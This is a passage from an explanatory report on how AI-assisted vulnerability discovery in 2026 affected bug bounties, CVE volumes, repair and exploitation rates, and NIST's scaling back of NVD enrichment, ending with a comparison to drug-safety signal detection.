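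Ending a bounty takes money away from the professionals who earned it. According to Oyama and colleagues, Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that even a smaller reward would put off some highly skilled researchers. They might find flaws that a quick AI scan misses, but nobody can measure how many reports are lost this way. A project can also keep its bounty and change what it pays for. CNCF suggests that projects review their rewards and consider whether giving minor flaws too much priority has encouraged more reports of them.

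Maintainers can spread reports out over time without rejecting any. Stenberg entered the 45 findings into curl's tracker over several days to soften the impact on his team. Aisle sent curl a separate list of 160 ordinary bugs, many with patches, and the team picked the ones it wanted to fix, in no particular order and with no deadline, according to *Daniel's week* of 25 September 2026. When OSS-Scanner sent another 25 low-severity findings in early December, the team put them off until after a release that already had 19 CVE records, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026. Anthropic also considers how many reports maintainers already have when it decides whom to contact, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

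A slower pace is worse for users because a flaw stays open while its report waits. If the finder hasn't sent the report yet, the usual countdown to publishing the flaw hasn't started either. The delay hardly matters for an ordinary bug, but it could give an attacker time to independently find a serious flaw that someone has wrongly rated as minor.

### When friction costs more than it saves

Oyama and colleagues built an economic model to test whether companies benefit when a bounty platform makes reporting harder. In the model, a company offers a bounty for serious flaws. Expert researchers join the search if their expected payoff makes up for what they put in, such as the time to build a demonstration. They then race attackers to find the flaws.

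The rules cost attackers nothing, because attackers don't file reports. When stricter rules drive researchers away, attackers win the race more often, but the company has fewer reports to check. Leaving out minor flaws, the company's expected cost is

damage from flaws that attackers find first + bounties + *β* × researchers' total search effort,

where *β* is the amount of checking that each unit of search effort creates for the company.

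In the paper's main example, stricter rules cut the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking is free (*β* = 0), the company's cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units, because attackers do more damage. If *β* is 0.4, the cost falls from 16.8 to 15.7, because the company saves more on checking than it loses to the extra damage. The two effects balance when *β* is about 0.21.

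The more a company stands to lose from a breach, the heavier the checking burden must be before stricter rules benefit it. The main example sets the cost of a breach at 30. The balance point falls to about 0.12 if that cost is 10 and rises to 0.85 if it is 100, although at 100 the stricter rules drive away every researcher. These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. If it can adjust the bounty, it never gains from stricter rules in the main example, because it could get fewer reports by paying less.

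A platform's operators might not notice the harm. The remaining researchers have fewer rivals, so each wins rewards more often, and figures such as the average reward per researcher improve even as attackers find more flaws before researchers do.

The model leaves out junk reports, although these are the main reason platforms introduced the rules. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws and that every report takes the same effort to check, which doesn't match curl's experience. The settings are illustrative, not drawn from company data, so a company can't use the balance point of 0.21 to judge its own rules. The model still supports preferring filters that remove worthless reports without putting off good researchers, but the GitGuardian case shows how easily a filter can reject a real problem.

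The paper also offers a simpler test that a company could apply using mostly its own records. A rule has certainly helped if

savings on checking and bounties > cost of a breach × drop in valid serious reports.

Suppose a new rule saves a company $50,000 a year, but the company receives two fewer valid reports of serious flaws. Even if attackers found and used both unreported flaws, the rule would still have saved money overall as long as each breach cost less than $25,000. If a breach costs more than that, this comparison can't show whether the rule saved money overall, because attackers may never find those two flaws.

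## Has faster discovery slowed repair or led to more attacks?

Between January and October 2026, organisations published 89,749 CVE records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Lbath and colleagues counted them and looked for slower repairs and faster attacks, which many people had predicted. The usual measures of speed showed neither, but they leave out flaws that nobody fixed. Most of the attack data also end before the autumn, when Britain's cyber security agency saw AI-assisted attacks rise.

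### More records, and more serious ones

The number of vulnerability records published each month nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. GitHub, Oracle, Microsoft, VulnCheck, the Linux kernel project and Google's Chrome team account for two thirds of the year's increase. Companies and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew by more than about 30% in a year. Third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, published only 1.6 times as many records as a year earlier. Companies always had access to their own code, so the new tools seem to have helped them more than outsiders.

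Nobody knows how much of the rise AI caused. Only 2,290 of the records (less than 3%) credit an AI system, but most records don't mention any tool. Some of the rise may come from more thorough record-keeping, since VulnCheck deliberately issued more records in the first half of the year.

Many of the additional flaws are serious. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and it also rose when Lbath and colleagues compared only the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Severe bugs that had been in the code for at least ten years turned up 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. That comparison covers most Linux kernel flaws but only 2% to 3% of the others, because their age is rarely known.

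### Repair times leave out the unfixed flaws

Repairs have not clearly slowed, as they should have if the extra flaws were overwhelming repair teams. In the 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories that Lbath and colleagues sampled, the median repair time for 2026 stayed within the range of 96 to 119 days that has held since 2016. The most recent quarter has the highest median of the series, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. Chrome's developers have become slightly faster, fixing outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, compared with 50 days between 2020 and 2023. Reports that credited an AI system took them 16 to 26 days.

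The steady median is only limited evidence that faster discovery hasn't slowed repair. The Zero Day Initiative gives makers 120 days to fix a flaw, and many of them probably plan around that date, so a team could lose most of its spare time before the median rose. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so they show only whether reports from AI systems have delayed work on other reports. The median also excludes flaws that nobody has fixed.

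Suppose the Larkpix volunteers receive 20 reports one year and fix them all, in a median of 30 days. The next year they receive 200, fix 20 at the same pace and leave the rest unfixed. The median is still 30 days, but the share of reports fixed has dropped from 100% to 10%.

Lbath and colleagues therefore also compared the share of reports that led to a fix:

| How reports reach the code's owner | Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
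|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the owner's workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Curated | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Curated | Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Curated | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
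| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automated testing services that predate AI models, and Project Zero is a team of researchers at Google. The other programmes use AI. Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of reports that came in small curated batches or through their own workflow, but only 5% to 26% of reports that came in bulk.

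Maintainers fixed Anthropic's reviewed reports about five times as often as the ones it sent directly. (The table has nine more reviewed reports than Anthropic's own count, given earlier.) Review probably helps, but the table can't show by how much, because one group may contain more very recent reports and the programmes differ in their targets and in how accurate and serious their reports are.

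Syzbot's record is the best check on whether AI caused the low shares of reports fixed. Kernel developers fixed only 26% of its reports within 90 days in 2019–2023, so the share of bulk reports fixed was low even before AI models were finding many flaws. AI has greatly increased the number of such reports. A low share can still mean many repairs. Anthropic's reports led to 629 fixes and Big Sleep's to 82, but 4,458 of Anthropic's reports remained open, compared with five of Big Sleep's.

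Companies that scan their own code are fixing more flaws. Oracle patched 1,449 in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and credited AI discovery for the increase.

### Thirteen firms with early access

Industry totals can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in 2026. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tried to isolate that effect by comparing 13 large firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. The 13 firms are the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing and IBM, which joined in May.

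Mosk used a method called difference in differences, comparing how much each group's disclosures grew between the six months before the April launch and the six months after it. Suppose disclosures by firms with access rose from 30 a month to 66, which is 2.2 times as many. If the comparison firms' disclosures stayed level, the estimated effect would be an increase of 120%. If they grew by 10%, the estimate would be 100%, because 2.2 divided by 1.1 is 2. Anything that raised both groups' disclosures by the same proportion cancels out.

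Mosk estimates an increase of about 120%, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Published flaws that a firm's own staff had found rose from about 4 a month to 32 on average, so the increase wasn't just firms releasing old reports from outsiders. As a check, Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

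#### Does the comparison group matter?

Most of the Chinese firms are very different from Microsoft or Apple. Before the launch, the Chinese firms published an average of 0.6 flaws a month each, compared with 29 for the firms with access. Five Chinese firms, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese rules also require makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restrict sharing the details abroad.

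Constant differences like these don't bias the estimate, because the method compares growth, but something else that changed for only one group around the time of the launch could bias it. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its disclosure rules then and found none. Other AI tools are harder to rule out. Google has its own bug-finding agent, for example, and the Chinese firms couldn't use the leading American models. Leaving Google out lowers the estimate to about 100%, as does allowing for the possibility that the 13 firms' disclosures were already growing faster.

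Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China, including security companies, chip makers and banks. The estimated increase is then only about 40%, roughly a third of the estimate from the Chinese comparison. Much of the gap is probably due to the shorter period covered, since the second comparison ends in May, before Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June. Even against the Chinese firms, disclosures were only about 27% higher in the first month of access and 68% higher in the second, measured from February. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations that received access at the launch, which would make the 40% estimate too low.

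The firms with access almost certainly disclosed more because of it, but the 120% figure is less certain. It measures their advantage over firms that had weaker AI tools, during a period when the model was new.

#### Did their repairs slow down?

Mosk found no slowdown. In 658 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, the firms with access fixed flaws somewhat faster relative to other makers, although the difference could be due to chance. The result rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. A second measure, the share of flaws fixed within 90 days, is too imprecise to help because its margin of error runs from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 55. Both measures leave out flaws that the makers hadn't fixed.

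Another test includes unfixed flaws, but it measures a later stage of repair, when Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu ship fixes to users for software that others wrote. Their median time to ship a fix for the 13 firms' published flaws stayed at one day. The share they fixed within 90 days may have fallen slightly, but probably by no more than 11 percentage points.

None of these tests covers flaws that a firm has found and kept private while it works on them. Anthropic's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms, and at that rate publishing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months. The comparison is rough, because other organisations also took part and some of those flaws may never get a CVE record. But Mosk acknowledges that a large backlog could be building up inside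 these firms without affecting the published repair times.

#### A smaller share exploited

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell after the launch, by 0.9 percentage points (about two thirds) relative to the Chinese firms.

The number of exploited flaws didn't measurably change compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, so the fall in the share of flaws exploited doesn't mean that users suffered fewer attacks. If attackers use 2 flaws out of 100 one month and 2 out of 220 in a later month, the share falls from 2% to 0.9%. More scanning lowers the share almost automatically, because the flaws it finds are usually ones that attackers weren't using. Without scanning, firms often learn of a flaw because someone is already exploiting it.

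Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive but not established. Within three months of publication, attackers had exploited 59 flaws at the firms with access and eight at the Chinese firms, too few for a precise comparison. The data rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. Any benefit from finding flaws before attackers do would also take time to appear, because attackers had largely developed that summer's secret attacks before the launch.

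#### Where outside researchers went

Early access also changed where other people looked for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in other non-Chinese companies' code. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch, since their reports to the 13 firms were already falling gradually in 2025. If the shift is real, it helps find flaws that the other companies might have missed, but it also sends more reports to teams that may not have the same AI tools.

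### Operators were already falling behind

Verizon's annual report on data breaches shows how well operators keep up with deployment, at least for flaws in the KEV catalogue. Sistany gives the figures:

| KEV flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully remediated | 38% | 26% |
| Left entirely untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to full resolution | 32 days | 43 days |

The security company Qualys supplied the data for this analysis, more than a billion remediation records over four annual reports, according to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The number of cases involving KEV flaws grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days. As in the Larkpix example, that median covers only closed cases, and organisations were closing a smaller share of them. (Full resolution takes longer than nine days, presumably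 because a company has to fix the flaw on every affected machine.)

Between 60% and 70% of KEV flaws were still open after seven days, regardless of how mature the organisation's security programme was.

These figures describe 2025 and earlier, so they don't measure AI's effect in 2026. The breaches in the same report happened between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Operators were therefore already falling behind before makers began shipping several times as many fixes. Attackers were also relying more on software flaws. For the first time in the report's 19 years, exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way into a network, ahead of stolen passwords.

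### No surge in attacks by midsummer

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) identified 1,061 flaws found with AI by combining a list of flaws credited to Anthropic with one from researchers at Berkeley. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the overall rate of 1.4%.

AI-found flaws therefore don't seem especially attractive to attackers, but the two rates aren't quite comparable. The overall rate divides all newly exploited flaws, including some that are years old, by the number of new records. The AI rate covers only the AI-found flaws themselves, many of which had been public only briefly when the count ended in June. With only 14 cases, the true AI rate could also be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

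VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. New CVE records grew by 45% over the same period. Attackers had exploited about 200 of the newly published flaws within 31 days, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

Whether attacks are getting faster depends on the measure. Lbath and colleagues found a median delay of 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022 for flaws that CISA added to its catalogue within 90 days of publication. Their 2026 figure covers flaws published up to mid-July. Garrity reports that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026.

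Garrity's median is much longer because it includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication. The median could also have fallen without attackers speeding up. With so many new records, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is recent, so the ones they exploit will tend to be more recent too. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had already used by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

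The security company Mandiant has recorded a much steeper fall in the average time between a fix and the first observed attack, from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. In 2025 it was an estimated minus 7 days, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the fix. Most of this fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. In 2026, public attack code appeared slightly later than before, a median of 5 days after a flaw was published, compared with 1 to 2 days in 2020–2025.

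Up to the summer, then, the records show more flaws without a matching rise in attacks. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have coped with the extra flaws, or that attackers may not yet have been using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues record.

### The autumn attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in early November of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents over the coming months. At that point, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

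This rise doesn't contradict the earlier data, most of which end before September. The timing also fits the spread of capable models. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out in August. In a test by Anthropic, it built complete attacks in 12% of attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 14%. Separately, it was shown to build attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each release came out. The NCSC attributes the rise partly to cheap open models and attack software originally written for testing an organisation's own defences. But there is still no good estimate of the share of break-ins that involve AI.

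The NCSC said that in the attacks it described, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel." That could mean that attackers are using flaws that already have fixes, or only that the kinds of weakness are familiar. Neither reading suggests that the rise in attacks comes from a stock of secret flaws discovered by AI. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC says that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses.

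New flaws play some part in attacks. After three parties reported the same PHP flaw in the autumn, attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed date for publishing the details. Lbath and colleagues cite this as a case where keeping a flaw private failed to protect users until a coordinated release.

For most users, the larger risk may come from flaws that makers have already fixed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how old the 495 newly exploited flaws were when attackers first used them:

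| Age at first known attack | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Attacked by the day of publication | 116 |
| 1–31 days | 75 |
| 32–365 days | 156 |
| More than a year | 148 |

Three in ten of the flaws had been public for more than a year. So flaws published during the 2026 surge could still lead to attacks in 2027 and later, especially on machines whose operators haven't installed the fixes.

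## Why did the US vulnerability database stop analysing every flaw?

Operators need to know that a flaw affects something they run before they can install a fix. Many find out through the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST has maintained since 2005. Its analysts could generally keep up with new CVE records until 2024, when they fell behind. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every record.

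### What enrichment adds

A bare CVE record might describe a flaw in ordinary prose, such as older versions of Larkpix mishandling pictures with a false width. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an NVD analyst enriches the record using the material it links to and other public information on the web, and a second analyst checks the work.

Automated tools depend most on one part of the enrichment, the list of affected products. The list uses a naming scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which gives each product and version a machine-readable name. A scanner can compare the names of a company's installed software with those in the database and raise an alert when two match. If nobody has added the names to a flaw's record, a scanner that relies on them will miss the flaw, even though the record is public.

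Compiling the product lists takes up more than half of the analysts' enrichment time, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), and it takes longer when a product isn't yet in NIST's dictionary of names. AI is probably making this worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, blamed discovery tools built on language models for much of the growth in product names. Analysts may therefore have more records to process, and those records may take longer.

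### How the backlog began

The analysts work for a contractor, which a larger company bought in 2021. The purchase made the contractor ineligible for the next contract because NIST had reserved it for small businesses. Managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement, but the old contract ended in February 2024 and they didn't sign a new one until May. Enrichment almost stopped in the meantime, and the new team wasn't fully trained until November. CISA had also ended its funding, which provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the NVD's money.

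NIST and the inspectors disagree about who was to blame. The inspectors write that the division chief didn't want to ask for more money. NIST's lawyers reply that the division did ask, and that NIST found $2.285 million for it in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, after a cut of about $20 million to NIST's laboratory budget. They also complain that the inspectors didn't mention the spread of AI. But AI doesn't explain how the backlog started. Enrichment almost stopped because the contract lapsed.

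By the start of June 2024, about 13,000 records were waiting, and NIST promised to clear them by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that this would have required its analysts to process about 6,200 records a month, a quarter of the backlog plus roughly 3,000 new records. By the end of 2025, they had not processed more than 5,000 in any month. Even a fully trained team working on nothing else would have processed only about 5,300 a month, too few to meet the deadline.

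### Record output and a longer queue

In 2025 the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year. But organisations published 48,171 new records that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and the backlog grew to more than 27,000 by the end of the year.

NIST says that submissions increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It may mean that they rose to 263% of the 2020 level, since the yearly total went from roughly 18,000 to 48,171. Either way, the 2025 team could have handled more than twice as many submissions as arrived in 2020.

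Better management would have helped, though probably not enough. In May 2024 CISA started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, but NIST refused to use the results until March 2025 because its system couldn't show that they came from CISA. The inspectors found at least 21,000 cases where both agencies had done the same task, using the same contractor, which cost NIST about $200,000 over 20 months. Minimising NIST's own severity scoring could free another $800,000 over two years. These are small sums for a programme that had about $7.6 million in 2023, though they would be a larger share of the enrichment contract alone.

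The supply of CVE records, which NIST's analysts work from, also nearly failed. In April 2025 MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE Program for CISA, warned that its federal contract was about to expire. CISA extended the contract at the last moment.

### The April 2026 rule

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws:

- flaws in the KEV catalogue, which it aims to enrich within one business day of their listing
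- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, which a 2021 executive order defines by features such as high privileges, direct access to networks or control over access to data.

Operating systems and identity management systems count as critical, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026).

The one-day goal addresses an earlier failure. The inspectors examined 226 flaws that CISA had added to the KEV catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025, and judged that NIST had enriched 34% of them too late. CISA added only about ten of these flaws a month, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the delays. NIST had told its analysts which flaws to enrich first but not how quickly to finish them.

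Flaws outside the three groups stay in the database with the status "Not Scheduled". (Programs that fetch the data automatically still receive the old label, "Deferred", as NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains.) NIST also gave this status to every backlogged record that entered the database before 1 March 2026. It may later analyse those that meet the new criteria, but only as resources allow.

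NIST no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the organisation that issued the record has supplied one. By August 2025, nearly 80% of issuers were supplying scores. The inspectors saw little value in a second score, partly because their own specialists rated the same flaw identically only 12% of the time. NIST defended its scores as consistent and independent of the vendors, and it can still step in if an issuer's score is clearly wrong. It has also stopped rechecking every enriched record that someone later changes, and rechecks only those where it knows the change matters.

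NIST concedes that "these criteria may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE." Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich or score a record, and it will schedule the work as resources allow.

Being able to request an analysis by email is a weak safeguard for users who rely on scanners. NIST probably wouldn't schedule the Larkpix record, because a picture library doesn't obviously belong to any of the three groups. The hospital's scanner might then have no product names to match, and the hospital's staff can't request an analysis of a flaw they have never heard of. If CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue, NIST would aim to enrich the record within a day, but attackers would already have begun exploiting the flaw.

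### Where the backlog went

Jericho, a blogger with experience in the commercial vulnerability-data business, recorded the numbers on NIST's public dashboard before and after the change (*NVD Gives Up*, 2026).

| Status | 14 April | 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting analysis or enrichment | 32,495 | 3,255 |
| Deferred or Not Scheduled | 94,546 | 123,755 |

The number of records awaiting enrichment fell by 29,240 overnight, and the number that NIST did not intend to enrich rose by 29,209. NIST had relabelled nine tenths of its queue, which now includes only the records it intends to enrich. It announced this openly, but anyone who looks only at the new queue could conclude that the analysts had caught up.

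In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (2026), Jericho further alleged that nearly 77,000 records had vanished, but NIST had probably moved them to another category, "Modified After Enrichment", which Jericho's comparison left out. The "Not Scheduled" total had fallen to 46,788 by 7 May, in drops of just under 20,000 at a time. That pattern fits NIST's stated plan to move the records it deferred in 2025 to the other category in batches over two weeks.

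### What happened after April

NIST's output kept rising. By 19 October 2026, the NVD had received 84,597 new records that year and its analysts had enriched 40,770, nearly as many as in all of 2025. These dashboard figures appear in *Pre-NVD Detection* (2026), a post by CrowdSec, which sells attack-detection tools. In September, the analysts enriched 5,047 records, more than in any month up to the end of 2025.

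That September, 15,069 records arrived, and the analysts enriched one for every three that came in. At the 2025 rate of arrivals, the same output would have shrunk the backlog by about 1,000 records a month. Over the year to October, the number of records enriched was 48% of the number that arrived. The share of new records enriched could be lower in both periods, because some of the work may have gone into older ones.

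In May, the inspectors projected that the year's CVE total would pass 60,000. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The old policy of analysing every flaw would have failed in 2026 even if every month's output had matched the best month's.

### Who does the work instead

Severity scores are fairly easy to replace. Most issuers provide them, and CISA's Vulnrichment adds missing scores, along with the type of weakness and advice on urgency. Product lists are harder to replace. CISA stopped making them in December 2024, partly because they took so long, which left NIST as the only government source. Some vendors try to supply their own, but the inspectors found that even large organisations struggle with NIST's format, so analysts have to redo the entries.

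Other databases fill part of the gap. OSV, an open database that Google started, lists the affected versions of open-source packages, so it could cover Larkpix itself but not the hospital's commercial records system. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in 2025, but it draws heavily on existing records, and copying a record doesn't add a missing product list. Companies also sell enriched data. Within days of the April announcement, VulnCheck pledged wider access to its enriched data, as Garrity (2026) described in *VulnCheck’s Commitment to Expanding Access to Vulnerability Enrichment*.

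The effect on users depends on where their tools get their data. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* calls the change bad news for organisations that depend mainly on the NVD for severity scores, and a setback for those whose scanners use its product lists. Tenable sells scanners, so it benefits if customers look for alternatives, but its description follows from how scanners use those lists to match flaws to software. The dashboard counts records, so it doesn't show how many flaws scanners have missed.

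The inspectors surveyed the cybersecurity professionals who had signed a 2024 open letter to Congress about the NVD's problems. Three quarters of those who replied were already relying on it less, yet 80% said it still offered data they couldn't get elsewhere. People who sign a letter of complaint aren't typical users, so the 80% figure is better evidence of the NVD's value than the first figure is of a general decline in its use.

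Leaving this analysis to users can also multiply the work. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to work out which products contain a flaw. NIST could do this once and share the answer with everyone, whereas 500 organisations doing it for themselves would spend 500 hours. Organisations with no analyst to spare would not get the answer.

### Was NIST right to stop?

NIST had a strong case for setting priorities. It could not enrich everything, and under the old policy an obscure plug-in could take up time needed for an operating system. The decision was "a recognition of reality," according to GCVE (2026), an alternative system for identifying vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) describes a forecast by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, according to which only a small share of flaws need fast action and that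 share has stayed steady. But the total is growing fast, so the number of flaws that need fast action is growing too.

Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, a company that organises outside security testing, goes further. He told The Record, in *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026), that "you cannot centralize vulnerability triage at this volume." His point is fair for deciding what to fix first, which depends on each organisation's own systems. It is less convincing for lists of affected products, because the affected versions of Larkpix are the same for everyone.

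Critics doubt that NIST can apply its own criteria. Jericho argues that many federal agencies couldn't list all the software they use, so NIST can't know which flaws belong in the second group. This is the most serious objection, especially for a component like Larkpix that is built into other products. Jericho is wrong to infer from the 3,255 records awaiting enrichment that NIST must be overlooking most government software. That number covers only the records waiting on one day, not all the software NIST considers relevant.

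Another complaint, from Jericho, is that VulnDB, a commercial database, did more than the NVD for a fraction of the NVD's 2019 budget of about $6 million. Jericho gives no accounts that would let readers check the comparison.

NIST might have done better to drop duplicate scores much earlier and spend the time on product lists, which few others provide. In June 2025 it adopted a policy of scoring only unscored flaws, but the inspectors found analysts still duplicating scores that December. The time saved would not have covered 15,000 records a month. To cover that many, issuers would have to supply usable product lists themselves, since they usually know their own products best. NIST is building a console that would let vendors submit product names in the right format. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA published a framework in September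 for improving the data in CVE records.

NIST is also trying to automate enrichment. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool it is developing to do this. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August the agency asked the public 30 questions about how to rebuild the database. In September, NIST held a webinar on using AI agents for enrichment. Automated enrichment could let NIST cover far more records, but a wrong product list can be worse than a missing one if it leads a hospital to believe its software is safe.

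## How does drug safety monitoring choose among more signals than it can investigate?

Drug regulators choose which suspected side effects to investigate, whereas NIST tried to analyse every vulnerability record and fell behind. The regulators use statistics to find harms that are reported unusually often for a particular drug, drop most of these candidates after a first review, and investigate the rest.

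Drug regulators depend on reports of side effects because trials before approval usually involve too few patients, for too short a time, to reveal rare ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved 560 new drugs between 2001 and 2019. By the end of 2024 it had taken safety action on 130 of them (23%), through withdrawals, stronger warnings and public safety notices, according to *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*.

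### Three overlapping databases

The FDA processes more than 2 million reports about drugs a year (Practical Neurology, *FDA Updates Adverse Drug Events Reporting Schedule*, 2025). In March 2026 it moved these reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also covers vaccines and cosmetics. Lakhan (2026) analysed over 32 million AEMS reports in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*.

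The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, which held 31.3 million reports at the end of 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, held 44 million from 160 countries in January 2026, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025).

Adding these totals together would count many reports twice, because regulators share them. EMA forwarded 658,743 to the WHO in 2025. The totals also overstate the number of patients. The 1,765,581 reports EudraVigilance received that year concerned about 1.13 million cases, because many were updates to earlier reports.

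The number of reports reaching EudraVigilance, most of them from outside Europe, rose by just 0.5% in 2025. Reports to the FDA surged earlier, from under 300,000 in 2004 to 1.2 million in 2014. Citeline's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace* quotes an FDA official who attributed most of the rise to industry but didn't know the exact reason.

### An unusual share of the reports

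Analysts find candidate signals through disproportionality analysis, which compares how often a harm appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others.

Take the medicine from the earlier example, whose patient fainted. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about it, and 20 of them mention fainting. It also holds 99,000 reports about other drugs, and 500 of those mention fainting. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is

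(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (500 ÷ 99,000) = 2% ÷ 0.505% ≈ 4.

Fainting therefore makes up about four times as large a share of this medicine's reports as of other drugs' reports.

*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes a common rule that flags a combination if the PRR is above 2, at least three reports mention it, and a statistic called chi-squared is above 4. Chi-squared grows as chance becomes a less likely explanation. It is about 43 here, so the medicine easily meets all three conditions.

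EMA and the WHO use related measures, as *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* explains. EMA uses the reporting odds ratio, which divides the reports that mention fainting by those that don't before comparing the drugs:

(20 ÷ 980) ÷ (500 ÷ 98,500) ≈ 4.

The combination of the medicine and fainting counts as disproportionate if there are at least three reports of it and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is at least 1. In the example, the lower end is about 2.6. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses VigiBase for the WHO, compares the number of reports with the number expected if the medicine and fainting were unrelated. The medicine accounts for 1% of all reports, and 520 reports mention fainting, so about 5 reports would be expected to mention both, but 20 do.

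None of these numbers measures risk, because the databases don't record how many people took the medicine. The 20 reports could come from 2,000 patients or 2 million. A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that patients faint four times as often, or even that they faint more often than other people. According to the editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, a disproportionality estimate reflects the reporting process as much as the drug. The editorial recommends repeating an analysis in a second database to see whether the pattern holds.

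### How reporting distorts the ratio

Publicity can raise a drug's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) even when the drug's effects haven't changed. If a newspaper story about fainting prompts 30 more doctors to each report an old case, the drug's fainting reports rise from 20 out of 1,000 to 50 out of 1,030, and its PRR jumps from 4 to almost 10.

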